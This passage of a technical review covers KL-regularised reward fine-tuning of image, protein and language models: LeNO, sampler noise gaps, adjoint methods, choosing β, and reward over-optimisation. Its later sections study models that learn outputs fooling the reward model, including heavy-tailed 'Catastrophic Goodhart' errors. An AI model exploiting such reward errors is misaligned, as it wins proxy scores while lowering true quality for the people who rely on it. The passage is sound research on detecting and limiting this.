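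On SDXL-Turbo, a one-step image generator, LeNO raised ImageReward from 0.76 to 1.02 with two network evaluations per image. Best-of-N reached 1.20 with 800 evaluations, and best-of-50 on LeNO's corrected noise reached 1.44 with 100. With the same correction for every noise vector z, improvement soon stopped, so the correction has to depend on z.

The reduction in computation is greatest when the reward is hard to compute. For proteins, each evaluation required designing amino-acid sequences and predicting how they would fold. LeNO doubled the share of designable structures from one generator, from 0.15 to 0.31. A search with 480 evaluations per structure reached 0.28. Training took about 36,000 evaluations, as many as the search would use on 75 structures. The generated structures became slightly more alike.

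Neither method can produce an output outside the frozen generator's range. Shin and colleagues point out that every method that aims for p* shares this restriction.

### Training with noise, sampling without it

Policy gradients need random steps, but people usually generate images with a noiseless sampler because it is faster. Sheng and colleagues study the difference in average reward between the two samplers when they use the same fine-tuned network. Let m be the noise level as a multiple of the standard diffusion sampler's, so that m = 1 is the memoryless schedule and m = 0 is noiseless. If the reward changes by at most C per unit of distance, their theorem limits the gap to

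m C G √( (L²A + 1)(1 − e^{−κT}) / κ ),

where G is the greatest noise strength in the forward process, L limits how fast the learned score can change, A bounds the mean squared size of the samples, and T is the length of the process. The rate κ measures how quickly nearby sampling paths converge.

The assumption behind κ is a serious weakness. As stated, it requires the forward drift, which turns images into noise, to push any two points apart. The drift in standard variance-preserving diffusion pulls points together, and variance-exploding diffusion has no drift, so the theorem covers neither. The paper analyses both separately for one-dimensional normal data with the reward −(x − 1)². There the gap is at most about 1/(2T) for the variance-exploding model and e^{−T²}/2 for the variance-preserving one. These results are reassuring but narrow, because fine-tuning can only shift the mean in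 these examples.

The control formulas suggest that a gap between the noisy and noiseless samplers can remain even if training reaches the path-KL optimum at noise level m. Without the noise, the velocity changes by only 2/(1 + m²) of the amount needed to reproduce the noisy sampler's distribution. This fraction is 100% at m = 1, 82% at m = 1.2 and 62% at m = 1.5.

| Noise level in training | ImageReward, sampled without noise | ImageReward, sampled with noise |
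|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.837 | 0.918 |
| 1.2 | 0.915 | 1.031 |
| 1.5 | 0.771 | 0.907 |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.320 before Sheng's group trained it on ImageReward with DDPO. Sampling without noise kept most of the gain. Across two training rewards and four measures, the noisy sampler scored higher in 22 of 24 comparisons, although the group remarks in the paper that the noiseless sampler did better for DDPO. Training at m = 1.2 gave the highest ImageReward score, but the advantage was very small when the group trained on PickScore.

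A gap remains even at m = 1, where the formula predicts none. The formula applies only loosely because DDPO has no KL penalty, and using a finite number of steps also introduces errors, which can be large. The base model of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues had a ClipScore of 24.15 with memoryless noise and 28.32 without noise, though in theory the two samplers produce the same distribution. In such a case, the reference distribution during training is noticeably worse than the one users see.

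Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching*, remove the mismatch by training without noise. Any control then has infinite path KL, so they penalise the size of the control directly, with β|u|^p/p at each time. The lean adjoint still supplies the direction of the push, and its size becomes

|u| = (|ã|/β)^{1/(p−1)}.

With p = 2, the push is proportional to the adjoint. With p = 4, an adjoint eight times as large only doubles the push, which spreads the change more evenly over time.

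The group acknowledges that this does not produce the tilted distribution. The difference can be large for fine-scale features. For a normally distributed feature with standard deviation s, a reward equal to the feature's value, and β = 1, the tilted distribution shifts the feature by s standard deviations, or 0.1 standard deviations when s = 0.1. Noiseless control with p = 2 shifts it by π/2 ≈ 1.57 standard deviations for any s. The penalty on the control thus has the same weakness as the unweighted velocity penalty.

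To save time, the group carries the adjoint back through only the last few sampling steps. On FLUX.2-Klein, a four-billion-parameter model, an update took 345 seconds with all 20 steps and 32 seconds with only one, while a DRaFT-1 update took 25 seconds. The one-step version also scored higher on the training reward after the same number of updates (0.413 against 0.382). On a smaller model, noisy and noiseless versions with the same truncation performed about equally, so truncation probably explains most of the improvement.

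With p = 2 and one step, the adjoint method kept far more of the base model's range than DRaFT or ReFL, another method that differentiates the reward, but its training reward was lower. A comparison at p = 6 is fairer because the rewards are nearly equal, at 0.470 for the adjoint method and 0.466 for ReFL. Coverage, which measures how much of the base model's range the new images still reach, was then 0.139 for the adjoint method and 0.047 for ReFL. Variety within a prompt, measured by the perceptual distance LPIPS, was nearly the same (0.424 and 0.431). The adjoint method therefore keeps more of the base model's range at similar reward, but its advantage is much smaller than at p = 2.

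### The methods compared

| Method | Needs the reward's gradient? | Memory during training | Is the exact optimum p*? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | No | States along each path | No, it has no penalty | Raises rewards on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with slightly lower scores when sampling without noise |
| DPOK, Flow-GRPO | No | States along each path | Only with memoryless noise or a tilted start | Flow-GRPO's penalty protected preference scores at almost no loss of task reward |
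| DRaFT | Yes | Network values for the last K steps | No, it has no penalty | High rewards, but DRaFT-1 had the lowest variety within prompts in two comparisons |
| Adjoint Matching | Yes | States along each path, network values for one step at a time | Yes | Matches DRaFT-1 on preference with more diversity |
| Noiseless adjoint method | Yes | As above, for the last few steps | No | Fast, with better coverage than ReFL at equal reward |
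| GRAFT | No | Finished images | Yes, for a reshaped reward | 8.81% relative gain in VQAScore on Stable Diffusion 2 |
| DiffusionNFT | No | Finished images and an older copy of the model | Not with a moving reference | Best text accuracy, with severe loss of general quality |
| CRD | No | Finished images and two older copies | No, its KL terms are approximate | Keeps general quality and converges faster than Flow-GRPO |
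| SQDF | Yes, through an estimate | Replay buffer of samples | Not with a discount factor | Its developers report high rewards with diversity preserved |
| NPO | No | Noise vectors and a small extra network | Yes, apart from its approximate KL term | Better balance of reward and quality than direct fine-tuning on images, text and proteins |
| LeNO | No | Noise vectors and a correction network | No, it optimises a lower bound | Gains on images and proteins with one correction per sample |

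## Setting the regularisation weight

A β of 0.1 can impose a strong penalty with one reward and almost none with another, because the tilted distribution depends on the reward and β only through r(x)/β. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so a published β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward.

β determines how much a difference in reward changes the odds of one output relative to another. Under p*, a reward advantage of 2.3β multiplies those odds by ten compared with the reference model. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If a reward model's scores all lie within 0.02 of one another, the same β changes no odds by more than about 22%.

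### Converting between conventions

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues multiply ImageReward by a number λ and give the KL a weight of 1. Their λ = 1,000 is β = 0.001 on ImageReward's own scale. Ziegler and colleagues rescale the reward to have variance 1 on the reference model's samples, and use β = 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. To put the first number on the second scale, divide it by the standard deviation s of ImageReward on the base model's images, because

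(r − β KL)/s = r/s − (β/s) KL.

If s were 0.5, λ = 1,000 would convert to 0.002, a fifteenth of the Reddit value of 0.03. The Reddit value would convert to λ ≈ 67.

The effective weight also depends on the training code. Some code subtracts β times the average log-ratio per token instead of the sum. For a 1,000-token answer, the weight per nat is then β/1,000, and it falls further as answers get longer. GRPO's loss averages both the reward term and the KL term over tokens, so for any one answer the averaging doesn't change their relative weight.

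In flow models, the noise level also affects the strength of the penalty. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) multiplies a fixed noise schedule by a constant a, and a = √2 gives the memoryless schedule. By the paper's formula for the KL of one step, a given change in velocity produces 1.6 times as much path KL at a = 0.7 as under the memoryless schedule, and about 50 times as much at a = 0.1. Lowering a from 0.7 to 0.1 without changing β would therefore make the penalty about 32 times as strong.

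Dividing advantages by the standard deviation s of the group's rewards, as Flow-GRPO does, multiplies the reward's gradient by 1/s but leaves the KL term in the loss unchanged. The effective weight in units of reward is therefore sβ. The scale of the reward no longer matters, but the effective weight now varies between prompts and over time. With a reward of 0 or 1, it is 0.5β when the model succeeds half the time and 0.1β when it succeeds 99% of the time, and it approaches zero as success becomes certain.

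This changes where training ends in the two-answer example, where the reference gives the rewarded answer B 10% of the time. With large groups and a correct KL gradient, the model ends up giving B 45% of the time at β = 1, compared with 23% under p*. At β = 0.2 it ends up giving B 100% of the time, compared with 94% under p*. Subtracting the penalty from the reward before normalising avoids the problem, because the division then scales the reward and the penalty by the same factor.

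### Running a sweep

A sweep can go as follows:

1. Score a few thousand outputs of the reference model, and rescale the reward to mean 0 and variance 1 on them. Keep the two constants fixed throughout training, because recomputing them would change the effective β.
2. Train at several values of β spaced by a constant factor, such as 1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.03. If the best run lies at one end, extend the range.
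3. At regular checkpoints, record the reward and the KL from the reference. For image models, use path KL and a measure of sample diversity. Plot the reward against each.
4. Compare runs at equal reward, and prefer the one with less departure.
5. Choose among the few best candidates with a held-out reward model, then with human comparisons that include the reference model.

Varying β by constant factors makes sense because equal increments can have very different effects. In the Gaussian example, halving β quadruples the KL. Finer steps are worthwhile near the chosen value because the optimum can switch abruptly from one kind of output to another.

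Plotting results against KL instead of β matters because Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KLs. For a task with a known reward, they also estimated the best reward possible at each KL by reweighting samples from the reference model. Their trained models fell well short of this frontier after 2 million continuations, but longer training closed most of the gap, so a run below the frontier may need more training rather than a different β. This result also weakens the suspicion of Monteiro Paes and colleagues that reinforcement learning has a structural limit, though the evidence comes from one small model on one task.

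The training reward alone is not enough to choose β, because it is nearly always highest with the weakest penalty. A held-out score or human preference may rise with KL at first and then fall. A sensible β gives the smallest KL beyond which these measures stop improving.

### Best-of-n as a yardstick

Best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring of n outputs from the reference model. It needs no training and no β, so it gives a fixed set of points to plot beside the sweep.

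Its KL follows the formula given for GRAFT. To derive it, let v be the share of reference outputs that score below a given output. Without ties, v is uniform between 0 and 1 for a random output and has density n vⁿ⁻¹ for the best of n, so

KL = ∫₀¹ n vⁿ⁻¹ log(n vⁿ⁻¹) dv = log n + (n − 1) E[log v] = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because log v averages −1/n. Texts are discrete, and the best of n may be the same text several times over. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is then an upper bound.

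| n | KL bound (nats) | Actual KL in the two-answer example | Average reward if rewards are normal | Highest average reward possible at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.42 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.29 | 2.34 | 2.52 |

The last two columns are in standard deviations above the reference model's average. Best-of-n reaches more than 90% of the possible gain in each row, so a trained model that scores lower than best-of-n at the same KL has a training problem that changing β will not fix. This comparison is practical only at small KL, because matching the 10 nats that Ziegler's group allowed for its sentiment task would take about 60,000 samples per output.

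### What published sweeps show

In Shah and colleagues' mathematics runs, accuracy kept rising as β fell to 0.05, the weakest penalty they tried, so the sweep doesn't locate an optimum. Their reward also came from checking the answer, which is the most favourable case for a small β.

Ziegler's group used a learned reward with unit variance and set β to 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) tried weights of 0.1 and 1 on a 125-million-parameter model, using an algorithm that controls KL through a squared-error loss. The weight determined both the KL and the level at which the reward settled.

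For images, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues report three settings of Adjoint Matching. The scores below are for images sampled without noise.

| β | ClipScore | PickScore | HPS v2 | DreamSim diversity | Diversity lost per HPS v2 point gained since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.32 | 18.15 | 17.89 | 56.53 | |
| 0.001 | 31.41 | 19.57 | 23.29 | 43.10 | 2.5 |
| 0.0004 | 31.64 | 19.71 | 24.12 | 39.88 | 3.9 |
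| 0.00008 | 31.65 | 19.76 | 24.49 | 37.24 | 7.1 |

Each cut in β loses more diversity per point gained on HPS v2 than the one before. The last cut, which is fivefold, adds 0.01 to ClipScore and 0.37 to HPS v2. The standard errors on the HPS v2 scores are about 0.27, so even the HPS v2 gain may be noise. On these figures, β = 0.0004 looks like a reasonable choice, unless diversity matters enough to justify 0.001.

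Liu and colleagues trained Flow-GRPO on GenEval, legible text and PickScore, with and without its KL penalty. The last three columns come from a separate set of prompts. Aesthetic Score and DeQA are automatic measures of image quality, and UnifiedReward predicts human preference.

| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on the task | Aesthetic Score | DeQA | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
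| None (base model) | | GenEval 0.63, text 0.59, PickScore 21.72 | 5.39 | 4.07 | 3.33 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 2.94 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 3.51 |
| Legible text | No | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 3.15 |
| Legible text | Yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 3.42 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 3.57 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 3.66 |

The GenEval rows compare results with and without the penalty at equal reward, and the results with the penalty are better on every other measure. The PickScore rows show why the plot needs a measure of diversity. The quality scores are about the same with and without the penalty, but without it the images converged to a single style, and different seeds gave nearly identical pictures. The group suggests that the quality scores didn't reflect this because they overlap with PickScore.

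### Holding the KL at a target

Ziegler and colleagues dealt with the variation between seeds by fixing the KL and letting β move. After each update they compute the relative error, limit it to 20%, and adjust β in proportion:

e = clip( (KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2 )
new β = β · (1 + 0.1 e)

With a target of 10 nats and a measured KL of 11, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. If the measured KL is 15, β rises by 2%, the most it can change in one update. β settles only when the KL is on target. If the model is also on the frontier, β then equals the frontier's slope. Doubling the reward would double the β at which the controller settles, so nobody needs to know the reward's scale.

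The target KL still has to be chosen by hand. Ziegler et al. used 6 nats for descriptive writing, 10 for sentiment and 8 for a test with a simulated labeller, each totalled over 24 tokens. Ten nats is 0.42 per token, and the same rate over a 1,000-token answer would give more than 400 nats. A target taken from one task therefore needs to be reconsidered when the output length changes.

The controller can also overshoot. The KL starts at zero, so β falls by 2% at each update until the model has moved away from the original. If that takes 100 updates, β drops to 13% of its initial value and then needs about another 100 updates to recover. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* describes a run that fits this pattern. PPO with an adaptive penalty, starting from β = 0.05, gained reward at first and then lost it midway. The paper attributes this to the model having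 moved so far from the original that the KL term dominated the reward. Starting at a β close to the final value, or holding β fixed for the first part of training, should reduce the risk.

Liu's group did something similar by hand, tuning the weight until the KL stayed small and nearly constant during training.

### Stopping early

A method with no penalty can limit departure only by stopping. In one idealised case, this is the same as penalising KL. Suppose training could change each output's probability freely, and raised log p(x) at a rate equal to the output's reward minus the current average reward. After time τ,

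p(x) ∝ p_ref(x) exp(τ r(x)),

which is the tilted distribution for β = 1/τ. Stopping twice as early would be the same as doubling β.

Ordinary gradient training follows a different path. If each output has its own adjustable score and a softmax converts the scores to probabilities, plain gradient ascent changes each score at the rate p(x)(r(x) − average reward). When two outputs have the same above-average reward, the more common one's score rises faster, so the ratio of their probabilities grows, whereas p* preserves that ratio. In a real network, outputs also share weights, which makes the path even harder to predict.

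A KL penalty and early stopping also behaved differently in experiments. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues varied β for Adjoint Matching and the number of updates for DRaFT-1, which has no penalty. Adjoint Matching gave better trade-offs between text consistency, predicted preference and diversity, and they found that results were much more sensitive to the stopping time than to β. The two methods also use the reward's gradient differently, so the comparison does not isolate the difference between a penalty and early stopping.

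Liu and colleagues held the algorithm fixed and concluded that the KL penalty is "not empirically equivalent to early stopping", because a well-tuned penalty reached the same reward with better images, though it needed longer training. The final scores in the table above are not enough to prove this, since an unpenalised model that kept training after it reached 0.95 could have deteriorated later. The fair test is to compare the penalised model with the unpenalised model's first checkpoint at 0.95.

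Early stopping can still be useful alongside a KL penalty, because the held-out score may peak before training reaches the optimum for the chosen β. Saving checkpoints adds little computation.

### A separate weight for each sample

Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*, let the weight depend on how good each sample is. (This is Jiajun Fan, not the Ying Fan of DPOK.) Their method, ADRPO, replaces β with

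β₀ − A,

where A is the sample's advantage, clipped to a fixed range. Samples that score above average receive a lighter penalty and the rest a heavier one.

For flow models, the penalty is the squared difference between the current and reference velocities, which the group calls Wasserstein-2 regularisation. The loss for an image generated by the current model and then mixed with noise is

A |v − u|² + (β₀ − A) |v − v_ref|²,

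where u is the velocity that leads to that image. Expanding the squares shows what the adaptive weight achieves. The coefficient of |v|² is A + β₀ − A = β₀, whatever the advantage, and the loss is smallest at

v = v_ref + (A/β₀)(u − v_ref),

averaged over the images that could have produced the noisy sample. A good image pulls the velocity towards it and a bad one pushes it away by an amount proportional to A. With a fixed weight the coefficient would be β₀ + A, which is zero or negative for a bad enough image, and the loss would then have no minimum. The adaptive weight prevents that instability. It doesn't remove the need to choose β₀, which divides every change in velocity just as β does in the ordinary objective.

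The image experiments used Stable Diffusion 3 with β₀ = 1, advantages clipped to [−1, 1], and CLIP score as the reward. ORW-CFM-W2 is an earlier method with a fixed weight.

| Model | ClipScore | CLIP diversity | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 29.27 | 5.08 | 0.97 |
| DPO | 31.30 | 4.78 | 1.48 |
| ORW-CFM-W2 | 31.42 | 3.86 | 1.22 |
| ADRPO | 32.97 | 5.13 | 1.61 |

ADRPO has the highest reward and keeps the base model's diversity. But the comparison with ORW-CFM-W2 doesn't isolate the effect of the adaptive weight, because the earlier method uses only non-negative reward weights and cannot push the model away from bad images.

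For language models, the group added the adaptive weight to GRPO, set β₀ to 0.04, and clipped the advantages used in the weight to ±0.04. GRPO's advantages usually have a standard deviation of 1, and if they are roughly normally distributed, only about 3% fall inside that range. The weight is then nearly always 0 or 0.08, so the method in effect removes the KL penalty from above-average answers and doubles it for the rest.

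Fan and colleagues report that ADRPO reached a final reward five times that of GRPO with a fixed weight of 0.04 on the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3. This ratio means little, because adding a constant to every reward would change it. They also plot reward against entropy instead of KL. Their test on audio questions is more informative because it measures accuracy. The seven-billion-parameter base model scored 68.6%, GRPO 74.2% and ADRPO 76.0%. Most of ADRPO's gain over GRPO came from questions about sounds, where accuracy rose from 77.2% to 82.0%, while accuracy on music fell slightly.

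Halving the clipping range gave 76.1% and doubling it gave 75.7%. The doubled range lets the weight fall to −0.04, which rewards the model for moving away from the reference on good answers. This made little difference, which suggests that the exact weight hardly matters on this task.

The main risk of ADRPO is that it restrains outputs with the highest advantages least, and if the reward is wrong, those are the outputs that exploit it. Neither the audio task, which has checkable answers, nor the small-model test examines this risk. GARDO instead applies its penalty where the reward looks unreliable.

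### Changing the weight after training

A sweep requires one training run for each β. In theory a single run is enough, because the tuned model already contains the reward. Dividing p* by p_ref leaves exp(r(x)/β), up to a constant, and raising that factor to a power γ changes the weight from β to β/γ. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) uses this to derive the model for any other weight:

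p_{β/γ}(x) ∝ p_ref(x) · ( p_β(x)/p_ref(x) )^γ,

or, in logarithms,

log p_{β/γ}(x) = (1 − γ) log p_ref(x) + γ log p_β(x) + constant.

The paper writes γ as λ, but this λ is unrelated to the reward multiplier in Adjoint Matching. Setting γ = 0 gives the reference model, γ = 1 gives the tuned model, and γ above 1 gives a model with a weaker penalty than the one used in training. In the two-answer example, the model for β = 1 gives B odds of e/9. With γ = 5, the formula gives odds of (1/9)⁻⁴ (e/9)⁵ = e⁵/9, or a probability of 94%, which is exactly the result for β = 0.2.

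Nobody can compute the normalising constant for whole texts, so in practice the two models' log-probabilities are mixed one token at a time and normalised over the vocabulary. This is only approximate. Suppose the reference model starts with token A half the time and token B half the time. The reward after A is always 0, and the reward after B is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. When β is lowered from 1 to 0.5, the exact model picks B 81% of the time and the token-level mixture picks it 78% of the time. Mixing always gives too little weight to tokens that lead to a wide spread of rewards when γ is above 1, and too much when γ is between 0 and 1.

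Errors in training matter more, because the formula holds only if the tuned model is the exact optimum for β, and any error in the model's log-ratio is multiplied by γ. Since interpolation shrinks such errors and extrapolation magnifies them, it is safer to train at the smallest β of interest and mix back towards the reference. A second, full training run can then use the most promising β.

*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) notes that running both models roughly doubles decoding time and memory. To avoid this, it chooses a mixture and trains a single model to match it by minimising the KL from the mixture at each token.

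Diffusion and flow models have a counterpart, which mixes velocities at each sampling step:

v = v_ref + γ (v_tuned − v_ref).

Classifier-free guidance has the same form, with the network's predictions with and without the prompt in place of the tuned and reference velocities. As with tokens, the mixture is exact only in special cases. If the reference is normal and the reward is linear, the optimal control is proportional to 1/β, so scaling it by γ gives the optimal model for β/γ. With reference N(0, 1) and reward −x²/2, the tuned model at β = 1 has variance 1/2. Mixing with γ = 2 and sampling without noise gives a variance of 0.25, compared with 0.33 for the optimum at β = 0.5. Using γ = 0.5 gives 0.71, which is closer to the optimum of 0.67 at β = 2. Each sampling step must evaluate both networks. Interpolating the networks' weights would require evaluating only one, but the formula for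 p* gives no reason to expect the result to lie on the reward–KL frontier.

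## When the learned reward is wrong

Write the learned reward as r(x) = v(x) + e(x), where v is the true reward and e is the error. The tilted distribution then rewards both:

p*(x) ∝ p_ref(x) exp(v(x)/β) exp(e(x)/β).

An output gains as much probability from an overestimate of its quality as from an equal amount of real quality. Overestimates and underestimates may cancel across the reference model's outputs, but they no longer cancel after training, because training favours overestimated outputs.

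Whether the true reward still rises depends on a covariance. Differentiating the average of v under p* with respect to 1/β gives

d E_{p*}[v] / d(1/β) = Cov_{p*}(v, r).

Lowering β raises the true reward only while the true and proxy rewards are positively correlated on the outputs of the model that is optimal at the current β. A good correlation on the reference model's outputs guarantees only that the true reward rises at first.

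Suppose the reference model gives an ordinary answer 90% of the time, a good one 9.9% of the time, and one that fools the reward model 0.1% of the time. The proxy rewards for these answers, in that order, are 0, 1 and 2, and the true rewards are 0, 1 and −1.

| β | Good answers | Fooling answers | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
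| 1 | 22.9% | 0.6% | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 0.35 | 58.9% | 10.4% | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 39.1% | 58.6% | 4.18 | 1.56 | −0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 99.6% | 6.86 | 2.00 | −0.99 |

The proxy reward rises all the way down the table, while the true reward peaks near β = 0.35 and then falls sharply. Labellers would see the answer that fools the reward model about once in a thousand outputs, so the model could score well on a held-out test and still overrate that answer.

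### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement of this rise and fall. They needed more labels than they could afford to collect from humans, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

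With d = √KL, and a and b as fitted constants that differ between the two methods, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d (a − b d)
reinforcement learning: d (a − b log d).

The constant a mostly sets the early gain, and b sets how soon the curve bends down. Under these formulas, the gold score falls back to the reference model's level at four times the KL of its peak for best-of-n and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. The group chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results of an experiment that went up to 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails close to the reference model, where its slope is infinite.

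Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked higher and at a larger KL. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons improved the results, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. A larger language model started from a higher score and gained less, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL as the smaller model's.

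Random error alone would not make the true reward fall. If the true reward v and the error e are independent and normally distributed, the true gain is a fixed share of the proxy gain, Var(v)/(Var(v) + Var(e)), so the true reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy might keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

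Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to over-optimise. A KL found to be safe with best-of-n therefore does not transfer to reinforcement learning.

### Did the penalty help?

Gao's group ran most of its reinforcement learning without a reference penalty. In a separate experiment, they varied the penalty's weight and found that the gold score depended only on the KL the model had reached. A heavier penalty acted much like early stopping, leaving the model at an earlier point on the same curve. At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy reward, as the theory of the reward–KL frontier predicts, but not the gold score. The group warns that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

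The finding seems to conflict with the Flow-GRPO results, where the penalty gave better images at the same GenEval score. They could both hold, because the penalty can help at equal proxy reward even if it does nothing at equal KL. If the penalty gives more proxy reward per nat of KL, a penalised model reaches a given proxy reward at a lower KL. Past the peak of the true reward, a lower KL means a better model. Plotting held-out image quality against KL for the runs with and without the penalty would test this explanation.

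Another remedy is to collect fresh labels and retrain the reward model. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gold score of b d log k, assuming that a and b stay the same in every round and that distances add up. They did not test these assumptions.

### Later tests on text

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. However, a quadratic in √KL (the best-of-n formula with an added constant) did about as well, so the data support the general shape of the curve more than the formula's logarithmic term. Correcting the objective for answer length did not stop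 over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They trained proxy reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and scored answers with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, a linear fit in √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak score, compared with 80.3% for a linear fit in √M and 57.1% for one in M. Reweighting the sampled answers by exp(r/β) instead of using best-of-n gave nearly the same results.

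For the smallest proxy, a linear function of log M explained 99.0% of the variation, so the data cannot distinguish it from a fit in √(log M). Statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels. Under either fit, adding more data brings steeply diminishing returns.

Their theory limits the true gain to

σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2qM) } ),

where K is the KL budget, σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, and q is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The useful KL budget therefore grows by at most 0.69 nats each time the data doubles. The theory assumes that every response has an independent reward, so a comparison reveals nothing about responses outside the dataset. Real reward models generalise, as these proxies did to new prompts, so the good fit supports the curve more than the explanation.

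Studies have found the rise and fall across methods and model sizes, but the exact curve is less certain. All three studies use a model as the judge, so they miss any errors that the judge shares with people or with the proxy. Stiennon and colleagues had human labellers judge their over-optimised summariser, and those judgements are evidence that the fall is real.

### Rare errors of enormous size

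The KL penalty can fail completely if a few outputs have huge errors. Suppose outputs with a total reference probability of 10⁻¹² have a proxy reward of 10⁶ and no true value, and a trained model gives them a probability of 0.001. The KL is

0.001 log(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 log 0.999 ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02 nats.

The proxy reward rises by about 0.001 × 10⁶ = 1,000. The other 99.9% of outputs are unchanged, so the true reward hardly changes. If the proxy reward were normally distributed with variance 1, a KL of 0.02 nats could raise it by at most 0.2.

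Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can happen at any scale when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^{−kt}, as it does for power laws. Take a large t and raise the probability of rewards above t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward, and the KL is at most about

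(c/t) · ( −log P(r > t) ).

If r is heavy-tailed, −log P(r > t) grows more slowly than any positive multiple of t, so the KL tends to zero as t grows. Since c can be arbitrarily large, the proxy gain is unbounded. If the true reward is light-tailed, its gain tends to zero along with the KL.

The low-KL model in the example is not the optimum p*, which gives the worthless outputs more than half the time for any β below about 36,000. A KL target of 10 nats allows them 39% of the time. Kwa and colleagues concede that such low-KL models are only one family of high-scoring models and that training may produce a different kind. Ordinary sampling would also be very unlikely to find an output with probability 10⁻¹². A search that follows the reward's gradient could find one much sooner, which makes the problem more pressing for methods such as DRaFT.

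### When errors have light tails

If v and e are independent under the reference model, the factors exp(v/β) and exp(e/β) tilt them separately. The true reward then has exactly the distribution it would have had if training had used v itself at the same β. The error adds to the KL but takes nothing from the true reward. Kwa's group proves that, if both tails are light and v has no upper limit, the true reward grows without limit as β falls to zero. (The proof needs tails lighter than every exponential, as normal tails are. With an exponential tail, which the paper also counts as light, there is no optimum once β is small enough.)

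Over-optimisation would never occur under these conditions, so at least one of them must have failed in Gao's experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that it was independence. They give an example in which v follows N(0, 1) and the error is zero, except for outputs with v between −1 and 1, where it follows N(0, 4). The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of v. Even so, strong optimisation selects the noisy outputs, because only they reach the highest proxy rewards. The paper gives the limiting true reward as 0, but it is 1, because the noisy outputs with v near 1 need the least error to reach a high proxy reward. Their point still holds, since the true reward can no longer grow without limit. If the noisy outputs were instead those with v between −2 and −1, the true reward would first rise and then fall towards −1. An unbiased, light-tailed error can therefore cause over-optimisation.

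To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, the group tested two open ones, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random tokens. The group also searched directly for token sequences with high rewards. The best one scored about 2.2, but its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

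These results are only mildly reassuring, because a sample of 16,000 texts can't directly show how the reward behaves on outputs as rare as one in 10¹², and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences. The tests also measure the reward rather than its error, though a light-tailed reward makes a heavy-tailed error unlikely.

Clipping the reward to a fixed range is a simple defence against huge errors. With rewards between 0 and 1, moving 0.001 of probability from some outputs to others can raise the expected reward by at most 0.001. Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping can make the reward wrong where extreme outcomes matter, as in financial trading. Clipping also doesn't protect against moderate errors, such as those in the three-answer example.

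### Chi-squared penalties

The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

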